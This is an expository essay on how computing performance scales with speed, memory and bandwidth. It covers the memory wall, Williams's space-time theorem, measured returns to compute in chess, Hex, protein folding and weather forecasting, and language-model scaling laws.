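However, extra memory can't replace bandwidth for a single user. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* describes NVIDIA's RTX Spark, a 2026 platform for laptops and small desktops, which has 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 300 GB a second. It has more room for the 70 GB model than an H100 does, but at that bandwidth it could produce only about four tokens a second.

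An operator can instead split the model between several chips, each of which reads its own share of the weights. Eight H100s could in principle produce 383 tokens a second for one user, but the chips have to exchange results to complete each token. If the exchanges take a millisecond per token, the rate falls to 277, and no number of chips can bring it to 1,000. Amdahl's law applies again, because adding chips doesn't shorten the communication. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that these messages are often small, so the delay before a message arrives matters more than how much data the links can carry.

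### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth for decades. William Wulf and Sally McKee named the resulting problem the "memory wall" in 1995. They considered a processor that finds four out of five items it needs in a small, fast store on the chip and fetches the fifth from main memory. If each fetch takes longer than the processor needs to handle five items, the program's speed depends only on memory.

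The table converts three estimates of growth to factors per two years.

| Source | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, about 20 years | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2010–2023 | 1.8 | 1.4 | no rate given |
| Ma and Patterson, 2012–2022 | 2.4 | 1.8 | no rate given |

The arithmetic figures differ partly because the sources count different operations. Epoch AI's figure is for 32-bit numbers and leaves out the roughly tenfold gain from doing 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits, while Ma and Patterson's is for 64-bit numbers on NVIDIA chips. All three sources find that arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues found that over two decades arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold.

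Epoch AI's newer data, which cover chips released up to August 2025, show that arithmetic speed at a given number format still doubles every 2.3 years. Growth in memory bandwidth may have sped up. Ma and Patterson report that each stack of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips went from 128 GB a second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026. NVIDIA also doubled the number of stacks per chip, from four in its Volta generation to eight in Rubin, the 2026 generation. If every stack ran at its top rated speed, bandwidth per chip would have risen about 13-fold from Volta to Rubin, much faster than the doubling every four years in Epoch AI's 2023 report. Ma and Patterson still expect the gap between memory and arithmetic to keep widening.

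These stacks also cost about 35 per cent more per gigabyte of capacity, and per unit of bandwidth, in 2025 than in 2023. Doubling bandwidth can therefore cost far more than doubling arithmetic speed, even if both add the same amount to effectiveness. Companies can make up for slow progress per chip by buying more chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped is growing 4.1-fold a year. But using more chips requires more communication between them, and communication bandwidth has grown the most slowly.

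### How large a training run can get

Communication matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model. Suppose a chip's share of the work is to multiply two n-by-n tables. The chip performs n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers in and out. If the same job is split between eight times as many chips, each chip's block is half as wide in every direction. Its arithmetic falls to an eighth but its data movement only to a quarter, so it moves twice as much data per multiplication. Past some number of chips, the links between them can't deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

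Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that for runs lasting three months, data movement begins to waste a large share of the hardware above about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. At the growth rate they assumed, developers would reach that threshold in around 2027. Faster links between machines could raise it to about 10^30 FLOP. By their estimate, a three-month run becomes impossible at any efficiency at about 10^31 FLOP, because signals take time to travel and much of training has to happen in order. Each layer needs the previous layer's output, and each update of the weights builds on the last.

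These are theoretical limits for chips and methods like those of 2024, and no one has tested them at that scale. The calculation leaves out some overhead, so real runs could hit the limits sooner, while new methods could raise them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better links would raise the limits at most a hundredfold, and that going further would require changing the training itself, such as by processing more data between updates or building wider networks with fewer layers. They expect both changes to be difficult.

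### Logarithmic returns to storage

Returns to memory can also differ from returns to speed on the same task. The lock with n switches may take 2^n attempts, but a program that tries the settings in order only has to store the current one, which takes n bits. The number of switches it can handle therefore grows linearly with memory but logarithmically with speed.

Chess endgame tables, by contrast, take a lot of memory but little speed. They list the result of perfect play for every position with a given number of pieces, counting the kings, so a program just looks up the answer. The number of positions grows roughly a hundredfold with each added piece. The sizes below are for Syzygy, the most compact format in common use.

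| Pieces | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) |

Each added piece requires nearly seven doublings of storage, so each doubling adds about 0.15 of a piece. The programmer who posts as syzygy gave the eight-piece estimate in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a 2026 thread on a chess-programming forum. He thought a good desktop computer could calculate one of the largest tables without pawns in about 12 days, and that the main obstacle to a complete set was finding someone to store two petabytes.

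Better compression helps only a little. An earlier set of seven-piece tables took 140 TB, and Syzygy, which records a different measure of the distance to a win, reduced that to 18.4 TB. Each added piece makes the tables about a hundred times larger, so this sevenfold saving is equivalent to less than half a piece.

Choosing which positions to store helps much more. *Op1*, from the chess website Lichess, covers only eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can be promoted until a piece is captured, so every move leads either to another position in the set or to one with seven pieces, which the older tables already cover. The set contains 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions and takes up about 69 TB, around 4 per cent of the estimate for all of them. Yet it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in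 real games. The number of pieces covered grows only with the logarithm of storage, but for real games this set provides about half the benefit of the eighth piece with a small part of the storage.

### Trading time for memory

The same chess program could do without the tables and search ahead instead, which takes little memory but much more time. Programmers often save memory this way, though the amount of extra time varies widely. When training a neural network, for example, they can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut memory use up to fivefold for only 20 per cent more computation. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues compared table formats and found that Syzygy was the most compact but also the slowest to look up.

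Code-breaking has an exchange with an exact formula. Trying every n-bit key takes about 2^n steps, while a complete table of answers takes about 2^n entries. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a method in between. The attacker does about 2^n steps of preparation once, stores M selected results, and can then find each new key in T steps, where TM² is about 2^(2n). Taking logarithms gives

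n = log₂(M) + ½ log₂(T).

Each doubling of memory adds one bit to the keys the attacker can break, and each doubling of speed adds half a bit. For a 60-bit key, the attacker can use about a trillion stored results and a trillion steps instead of searching a billion billion keys. The work of preparing those results still doubles with every added bit, so the formula applies only to an attacker who has already done it.

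### Williams's theorem

A program that runs for t steps can't write to more than about t units of memory. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that the same computation can always be done with slightly less, about t/log(t), and for fifty years nobody improved on this for the standard model of computation. Ryan Williams then proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that about √(t log t) is enough. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs at most about 6 million units of memory under his theorem, compared with 25 billion under the old one.

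Williams divides the run into blocks of b steps. Computing one block requires the results of only a few earlier blocks, which in turn depend on a few others, so the calculation forms a tree with about t/b levels. The obvious method stores a result of size b at every level, which takes about t units of memory and saves nothing. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees by adding new data to data already in memory and later undoing the change. Their method needs about b units for the results and only about log(b) more for each level. The total is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

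The saving requires an enormous amount of time. Processing a block of b steps this way takes a number of steps exponential in b. For the trillion-step calculation, the number of steps would have nearly two million digits. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) therefore calls practical applications unlikely.

The theorem also covers only multitape Turing machines, which read their memory one cell at a time along long tapes, whereas a real computer can jump to any address. Williams extended the result to such computers only for programs that can work out in advance, with little computation, which addresses they will use. He left the general case open. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) proves a similar bound for circuits, whose connections are fixed. None of these results is about bandwidth, and a method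 that recalculates so much would move far more data than the original program.

The theorem changes a constant in the logarithmic claim but leaves the logarithm in place. If a problem takes 2^n steps, it needs at most about 2^(n/2) memory, so doubling the memory makes room for problems about two units larger instead of one, though the machine still needs enough time to solve them. A corollary is that some problems solvable with s units of memory need nearly s² steps or more, so a machine with twice the memory may need almost four times the speed to make full use of it.

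### One logarithm or three

There are two natural ways to put the three resources into the formula. Writing S for speed, M for memory and W for bandwidth, each as a multiple of the reference machine's, the first adds their logarithms:

E = a + b₁ log₂(S) + b₂ log₂(M) + b₃ log₂(W).

The second counts only the scarcest:

E = a + b log₂(the smallest of S, M and W).

This assumes that the reference machine is balanced for the task, meaning that all three resources run out together. If they grow by the same factor, the two formulas agree, with b equal to b₁ + b₂ + b₃.

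The sum fits Hellman's method, where an attacker can replace memory with time at a fixed rate. As a general formula it overstates effectiveness, because it implies that enough speed can make up for any shortage of memory or bandwidth. The H100 serving one user is a counterexample. Over the two decades that Gholami and colleagues studied, arithmetic speed doubled nearly 16 times and memory bandwidth fewer than 7 times. A program limited by bandwidth throughout would have gained fewer than 7 steps of effectiveness, but the sum would also count the nearly 16 doublings of speed, which the program could not use.

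The scarcest-resource version is therefore the better default, and it is usually close to right for a fixed program. It is too strict for the best possible program, because a good programmer will redesign the software to use less of whatever is scarce, as with the fivefold memory saving in training. The balance also has to be worked out separately for each task, because a chip limited by bandwidth when serving one user can be limited by arithmetic when serving 300.

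## Measured returns in games, weather forecasting and other sciences

Researchers have usually measured returns to speed or compute, seldom to memory or bandwidth. Thompson, Ge and Manso made the broadest attempt in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields, and for each field fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

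| Field | Scale | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less | 73 to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

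Each doubling of computing power was associated with about 73 more Elo points in chess, 74 in Go and a tenth of a degree less error in weather forecasts.

### Where the figures come from

The chess records run from 1957 to 2019. Programs earned their ratings against people until 2006 and against each other afterwards, because by then they were better than any human player. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, while the number of positions that programs examined per second grew by 38 per cent a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would account for 34 of the 37.6 points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on a similar figure of 200 points.

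The computing power used by Go programs has nearly doubled every year since 1990. Their ratings follow the line much less closely, probably in part because new methods arrived abruptly. One of these methods, Monte Carlo tree search, appeared in 2006 and at first judged a position by playing out many random games from it.

The weather figures come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average error of its temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each block affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the blocks takes about eight times the computation, which on the fitted line reduces the error by 0.3 degrees. The computation needed follows a power law in block size, whereas in chess it grows exponentially with how far ahead the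 program looks. The logarithm in weather forecasting must therefore have a different origin, which is that going from 20-kilometre to 10-kilometre blocks helps no more than going from 200 to 100 did. Meteorologists would like one-kilometre blocks with more detail in each, which would take about 2,000 times the computing power and, on the same line, reduce the error by another 1.1 degrees.

Oil companies use computers to reconstruct the rock below the surface from the echoes of shock waves. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies, but dropped two for lack of data and then Chevron because its recorded success rate often jumped between zero and 100 per cent from one year to the next. For BP, they found that the success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, but fell by 14 points a year as the company used up the easier sites. BP's computing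 power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. By these estimates, the added computing power would have raised the success rate by 228 percentage points, while the harder sites would have lowered it by 294. That two such large effects nearly cancel suggests that the fit could not properly separate the effect of computing power from that of time, so the 43-point estimate deserves little trust.

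### Hardware and software improving together

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields. The percentages are values of R², the share of the variation in performance that the straight line reproduces. A high R² can't separate the effect of hardware from that of better software written over the same decades, because in a steadily improving field a straight line would also fit well if performance were plotted against the date. Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this by crediting computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to harness it, so the remaining 12 per cent in chess can't be a measure of what better algorithms contributed.

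In chess, computing power measured in positions examined per second depends partly on the software, because a program that judges each position more carefully examines fewer of them. Running new software on old hardware helps separate the effects of the two. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), the program Stockfish 8 plays at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and would still reach about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 PC. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov that year, but Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 could have matched him on a 1994 PC.

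A common check on two rising trends is to compare their changes, in this case to see whether performance rose most when computing power did. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the gain in chess fell from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and changes in computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation. BP's gain halved. Among the weather forecasts, only those for three days ahead still had a statistically significant result. Go held up better, at 209 points. Thompson and colleagues point out that the check is strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new computer.

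Their main argument that hardware caused the gains is based on how people in these fields work. NOAA, for instance, tests the value of a computer twice as fast by letting a calculation run for two hours instead of one. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers, presumably because they had reason to think it would help. This is convincing evidence that more hardware improves results, but we can't tell from it how much of the 242 points came from hardware.

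Five fields are also a small sample, and most of their programs rely on search or simulation, where a better answer requires much more computation. Thompson and colleagues expect the same pattern across much of science and engineering. They may be right, but fields whose users saw no reason to keep buying faster computers would be less likely to appear in a survey like this one.

### Logarithm or power law

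Economists usually describe output as a power law of the inputs. Thompson and colleagues prefer a logarithm because performance improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. They also fitted power laws to the same data, which did about as well. The power law's R² is lower for chess (0.80 instead of 0.88) and oil (0.78 instead of 0.85), higher for Go (0.63 instead of 0.49), and within 0.03 elsewhere. These differences are hard to interpret because the logarithmic fits predict the score and the power-law fits predict its logarithm. The paper doesn't formally test which curve fits better.

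The fitted exponents are all between 0.02 and 0.11, so small that a power law is hard to tell from a logarithm. With the exponent of 0.05 found for chess and Go, a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the rating by 1.12.

Another reason to prefer the logarithm for Elo ratings is that only differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no predictions and leave the gain per tenfold increase at 242 points, but it would change the exponent of the power law.

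On the other scales neither curve has this advantage, and the straight line eventually reaches impossible values. If NOAA's three-day error kept falling by a third of a degree per tenfold increase, it would reach zero after about nine more tenfold increases and then become negative. A protein score cannot exceed 100, and a drilling success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The different scales also prevent comparisons between fields, since nobody can say whether 242 Elo points are a bigger improvement than a third of a degree.

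### Chess programs against themselves

Experimenters can keep the software fixed by having a program play a copy of itself that has less time or searches less deeply. Ken Thompson pioneered this method in the early 1980s with Belle, then the world computer-chess champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the results. In the experiment published in 1982, versions of Belle that searched up to eight moves (single turns) deep played versions that searched one move less. Each extra move of depth added an average of 246 Elo points. A larger experiment the next year found a gain of 217. If each extra move multiplies the work by 5.9, as it does with ideal pruning, the gains are 85 to 96 points per doubling of speed.

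Belle's gains hardly seemed to shrink as the search got deeper, but each match had only 20 games. A score of 80 per cent in 20 games is consistent with a true advantage of about 90 to more than 600 Elo points. Heinz concluded that no earlier experiment of this kind had enough games to show whether the gains shrink with depth, and estimated that each match needed at least 1,000.

He therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Searching seven moves deep instead of six gained 169 points, but searching twelve deep instead of eleven gained only 84. The decline was statistically significant. Haworth (2002) gives figures for the same experiment, with 3,000 games in each of the deepest matches. The last three one-move increases in depth gained 115, 92 and 84 points.

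These experiments varied search depth, which depends only indirectly on hardware. *Doubling of time control*, by fastgm, a member of a chess-programming forum, varied thinking time instead. He doubled it eight times for the program Komodo 9.3, from about 0.2 to 50 seconds a move, and played 3,000 games for each doubling. The successive gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo points. Yet every doubling, from the first to the last, let Komodo search about 1.8 moves deeper. Depth therefore grew almost exactly with the logarithm of time, as the arithmetic of game trees predicts, while the rating grew more slowly than the logarithm.

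The decline is steeper for stronger programs. The table shows some results from rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021), in which each of eleven programs played a copy of itself that had twice the time.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | 36 to 44% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | +120 | +106 | +89 | +71 | 46 to 53% |
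| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | 65 to 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | 83 to 89% |

For Fruit, a chess engine about as strong as a human grandmaster, the returns are close to logarithmic over the whole range. For Stockfish 14, doubling the hardware at first adds a third as much playing strength as it does for Fruit, and later doublings add even less.

### Why draws shrink the gain

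A draw counts as half a point, and very strong players draw most of their games. If 89 per cent of games end in draws, a player that wins all the others scores only about 55 per cent, a lead of 38 Elo points. Extra skill increases that lead only if it turns some of the draws into wins.

The scores and draw rates imply that, with two seconds a move against one, Stockfish 14 won about 13 per cent of its games and lost fewer than 3 per cent, or five wins for every loss. By the same calculation, Fruit won 48 per cent and lost 13 per cent, or fewer than four wins for every loss. In decisive games, the extra second therefore helped Stockfish more than Fruit, although Stockfish gained less than a third as many Elo points.

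Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from openings that favour one side and playing each opening twice with colours reversed. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, compares matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. From balanced openings, giving the older version eight times as much thinking time cut its deficit from 72 to 7 Elo points, or about 21 points per doubling. From unbalanced openings, it gained 39 points per doubling. The project also uses a score based on the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, which depends much less on the openings. On that scale, each doubling added 52 points from balanced openings and 57 from unbalanced ones.

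Blass (2026) wrote in the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling a chess program's speed used to gain about 70 Elo points but now gains top programs almost nothing. This is nearly true of ordinary ratings from balanced openings, but much of the shrinkage comes from draws. Some of it may be real, because the gain on the scale of pairs also fell somewhat as thinking time increased. In games played six times as fast, a doubling was worth 64 to 67 points on that scale. Guid and Bratko (2007) tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns to deeper search also depend on which side stands better and on how well the program judges positions.

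### Training and search in Hex

Hardware can also improve a program through training. AlphaZero uses compute first to train its neural network and then to search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the returns to both in Hex, where two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. He rated these versions by their games against each other and used an older program that plays perfectly to fix the top of the scale.

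Jones looked at the strongest program for each amount of training compute. Below some minimum, the programs played at random. Above it, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, at the same rate on every board, until play was perfect. That is about 150 points per doubling, twice the figure for the history of chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, and notes that the same relationship is a power law on another scale of playing strength.

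Jones's rule of thumb is that a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the games. He pointed out that if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, a player with twice as many draws would also win two-thirds of the time. Perhaps training in Hex works like collecting strategies at random, and whoever finds the best one wins. Jones acknowledged that the similarity could be a coincidence.

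The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each one-row increase in board size. The largest board a program can master therefore grows with the logarithm of compute, by about a third of a row per doubling. Because Jones used one method throughout, his results isolate the effect of compute far better than the history of chess does. A better method might still gain more from each doubling, or need less compute to begin with.

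Training and search could partly replace each other. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. Which option uses less compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Training ten times as much adds nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search compute, so it reduces the total only if the original program would have used more than about 9.6 times its training compute on search over its lifetime. Jones was surprised that the exchange was so close to even, since search seems to need much less compute than training. He explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

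### Protein folding before and after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994, teams have tested their programs every two years in a contest called CASP, on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best entries scored around 40 out of 100 for about a decade. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score over all proteins was 92.

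AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 both fall on the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, but this is weak evidence that computing power produced the improvement. Only five of the about 200 papers they checked gave enough information to estimate the computation used. AlphaFold 2 used by far the most of the five, so it largely determined the slope of the line it appears to confirm. They had to guess the first AlphaFold's computation by multiplying another program's by four.

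The same paper has a much better test of hardware alone. The Rosetta@home project, which runs protein-folding software on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers, gave the same program more computation by having it produce more candidate structures for each protein. On the hardest proteins, each tenfold increase in computation raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100, about a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the comparison across programs. (The figure in the paper's text is 3 per cent, which doesn't match its coefficient of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.) At that rate, Rosetta would need more than 180 tenfold increases, a physically impossible amount of computation, to get from its 32 points to AlphaFold 2's score.

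AlphaFold 2 nevertheless needed a lot of hardware. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 cores of specialised AI chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate that this took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. A desktop computer from 2000, performing a billion operations a second, would have needed nearly 400,000 years. Once trained, the network can predict a typical protein's shape in minutes on one graphics chip, though it also has to search large databases for related proteins. Training relied on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and counts of operations don't include that work.

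### Weather forecasts learned from past weather

Conventional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air and heat. In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that instead learns from past records to predict the weather six hours ahead. In tests it was more accurate than the leading conventional model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length.

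GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, while DeepMind says a conventional forecast takes hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. Training GraphCast took 32 chips about four weeks, as much chip time as roughly 1.3 million of its forecasts. If a conventional forecast used 300 machines for an hour, the training would match 72 conventional forecasts in machine-hours. It would match many more in arithmetic operations, because an AI chip does more arithmetic per hour than an ordinary machine. Even so, a weather service that issues several forecasts a day for years can spread the training computation over thousands of forecasts.

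This still leaves out the computing done by the conventional systems GraphCast depends on. GraphCast was trained on nearly four decades of past weather that ECMWF had reconstructed by combining observations with its conventional model. It also starts each forecast from a conventional estimate of current conditions, so weather services can't yet run it without the older system.

ECMWF began running its own learned model operationally in February 2025. It reported that the model was up to 20 per cent better than conventional models on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, though on a coarser grid. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast, and said it uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of its conventional model. A cut that large should make forecasts about 0.8 degrees worse, according to the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted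 to NOAA's history. NOAA instead reported better forecasts of large-scale weather, although the new model was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

AlphaFold and the learned weather models are serious evidence against treating any of these historical lines as an upper bound on how effective software can be on given hardware. The chips of 2020 could run a far better protein-folding program than Rosetta, but generating more candidate structures with Rosetta would never have shown this. Estimating a and b in the formula E = a + b log₂(H) from the older programs would have put the maximum effectiveness much too low.

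Both cases are compatible with logarithmic growth from a higher starting level. A single trained model shows what is possible with one amount of hardware, but not how much the next doubling would add. To measure that, researchers have to train the same kind of model with many different amounts of compute, as Jones did for Hex.

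## Returns to compute in neural networks

Researchers have varied compute more thoroughly with language models than with any other kind of program. A large training run is expensive, so developers first train many small models and use them to predict how well the large one will perform. The formulas they fit to these experiments are called scaling laws, and Altman cited them as the evidence for his claim that returns are logarithmic.

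### What a scaling law measures

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. A training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

Researchers measure the remaining error with a quantity called the loss. They take the probability p the model gave each correct token, calculate −ln(p), and average the results over a large amount of text, usually text the model has not seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 20 per cent would have a loss of 1.61.

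The best-known scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. E, which stood for effectiveness in earlier formulas, is here the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can continue in more than one way. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss, L − E.

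Training takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to change the weights. With a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model must therefore train on less text. If the developer always chooses the best compromise, the formula becomes

L = E + k/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

The reducible loss is then a power law in compute, and k is another constant.

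### Two estimates and their corrections

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the loss fell as a smooth power law over many orders of magnitude, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for text and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters, for example, cut the loss by 5 per cent. Their formulas had no floor E, though they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They recommended using most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more text.

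Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues proposed the formula above in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but the rule applies only to getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often go far beyond 20, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

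The constants originally published for Chinchilla's formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of the points in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's own design. The corrected ones imply about 20. A later refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which uses only runs below 10^21 FLOP, differs again.

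| Fit | Floor E | α | β | Compute exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.178 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.199 |

All three exponents for compute are at least three times the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that most of this gap comes from differences in method. They used the Hoffmann formula to generate artificial results for models as small as those in the 2020 study, left out the same parameters as Kaplan and colleagues, and fitted a power law with no floor. The exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 2020 figures of 0.050 to 0.057. A power law without a floor is fitted to the whole loss, much of which no amount of compute can remove, so its exponent is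 smaller than the exponent for the reducible part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found the same effect in a single set of experiments, with an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one.

### Why a small exponent looks like a logarithm

If an error falls as C^−α, where C is compute, it falls almost linearly with the logarithm of compute as long as α ln C is small, because C^−α = e^(−α ln C) ≈ 1 − α ln C. The relationship is not exactly logarithmic, since each doubling of compute reduces the error by less than the one before. The table compares the power law with this approximation for α = 0.05, with the reducible error starting at 100 per cent.

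| Increase in compute | Power law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 88% |
| 100 times | 79% | 77% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 65% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 31% |
| 1 billion times | 35% | −4% |

This line has the curve's initial slope. A line fitted to the whole thousandfold range would stay within one percentage point of the curve. Over a millionfold range, the first line falls clearly below the curve, and it reaches zero error at about 485 million times the original compute. Someone who mistook the power law for a logarithm would expect too much from further scaling.

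The approximation works over a much shorter range when the exponents are larger, as they are in the corrected fits. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula predicts these losses for the best choice of model size and text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.306 | |
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 0.164 |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 0.109 |
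| 10^24 | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about a third less than the one before, so returns measured by loss are worse than logarithmic. The lower rows extrapolate well beyond the small models used for the fit, so their exact values are unreliable. At 10^26 FLOP the reducible loss is only 0.063, less than the difference between any two of the three estimates of the floor, so we can't determine from these fits how much room for improvement is left. Researchers also haven't settled on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions and that mostly predicted larger runs more accurately in the paper's own tests.

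*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that exponents this small make further scaling unsustainable, because with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. The arithmetic is right, but halving the loss is an odd target. If a model has a loss of 2.3 and a floor of 1.8, no amount of resources can halve its loss. Whether a smaller reduction is worth the resources depends on what the model can do afterwards, which the loss doesn't measure.

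### From smooth loss to S-shaped test scores

Users mostly care whether an answer is right. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. Suppose also that a small model gets each step wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves that rate. The error rate per step then follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.3.

| Compute | Errors per step | Problems solved |
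|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.16% | 92% |

As compute increases, the error rate falls smoothly, but the share of problems solved stays near zero at first, then climbs steeply and levels off below 100 per cent. Between 100 and 100,000 units of compute, each tenfold increase adds 20 to 25 percentage points to the share solved, so anyone who tested only models in that range would report logarithmic returns. The method would seem useless to someone who tested only the smallest models, and would seem to have stopped improving if they tested only the largest.

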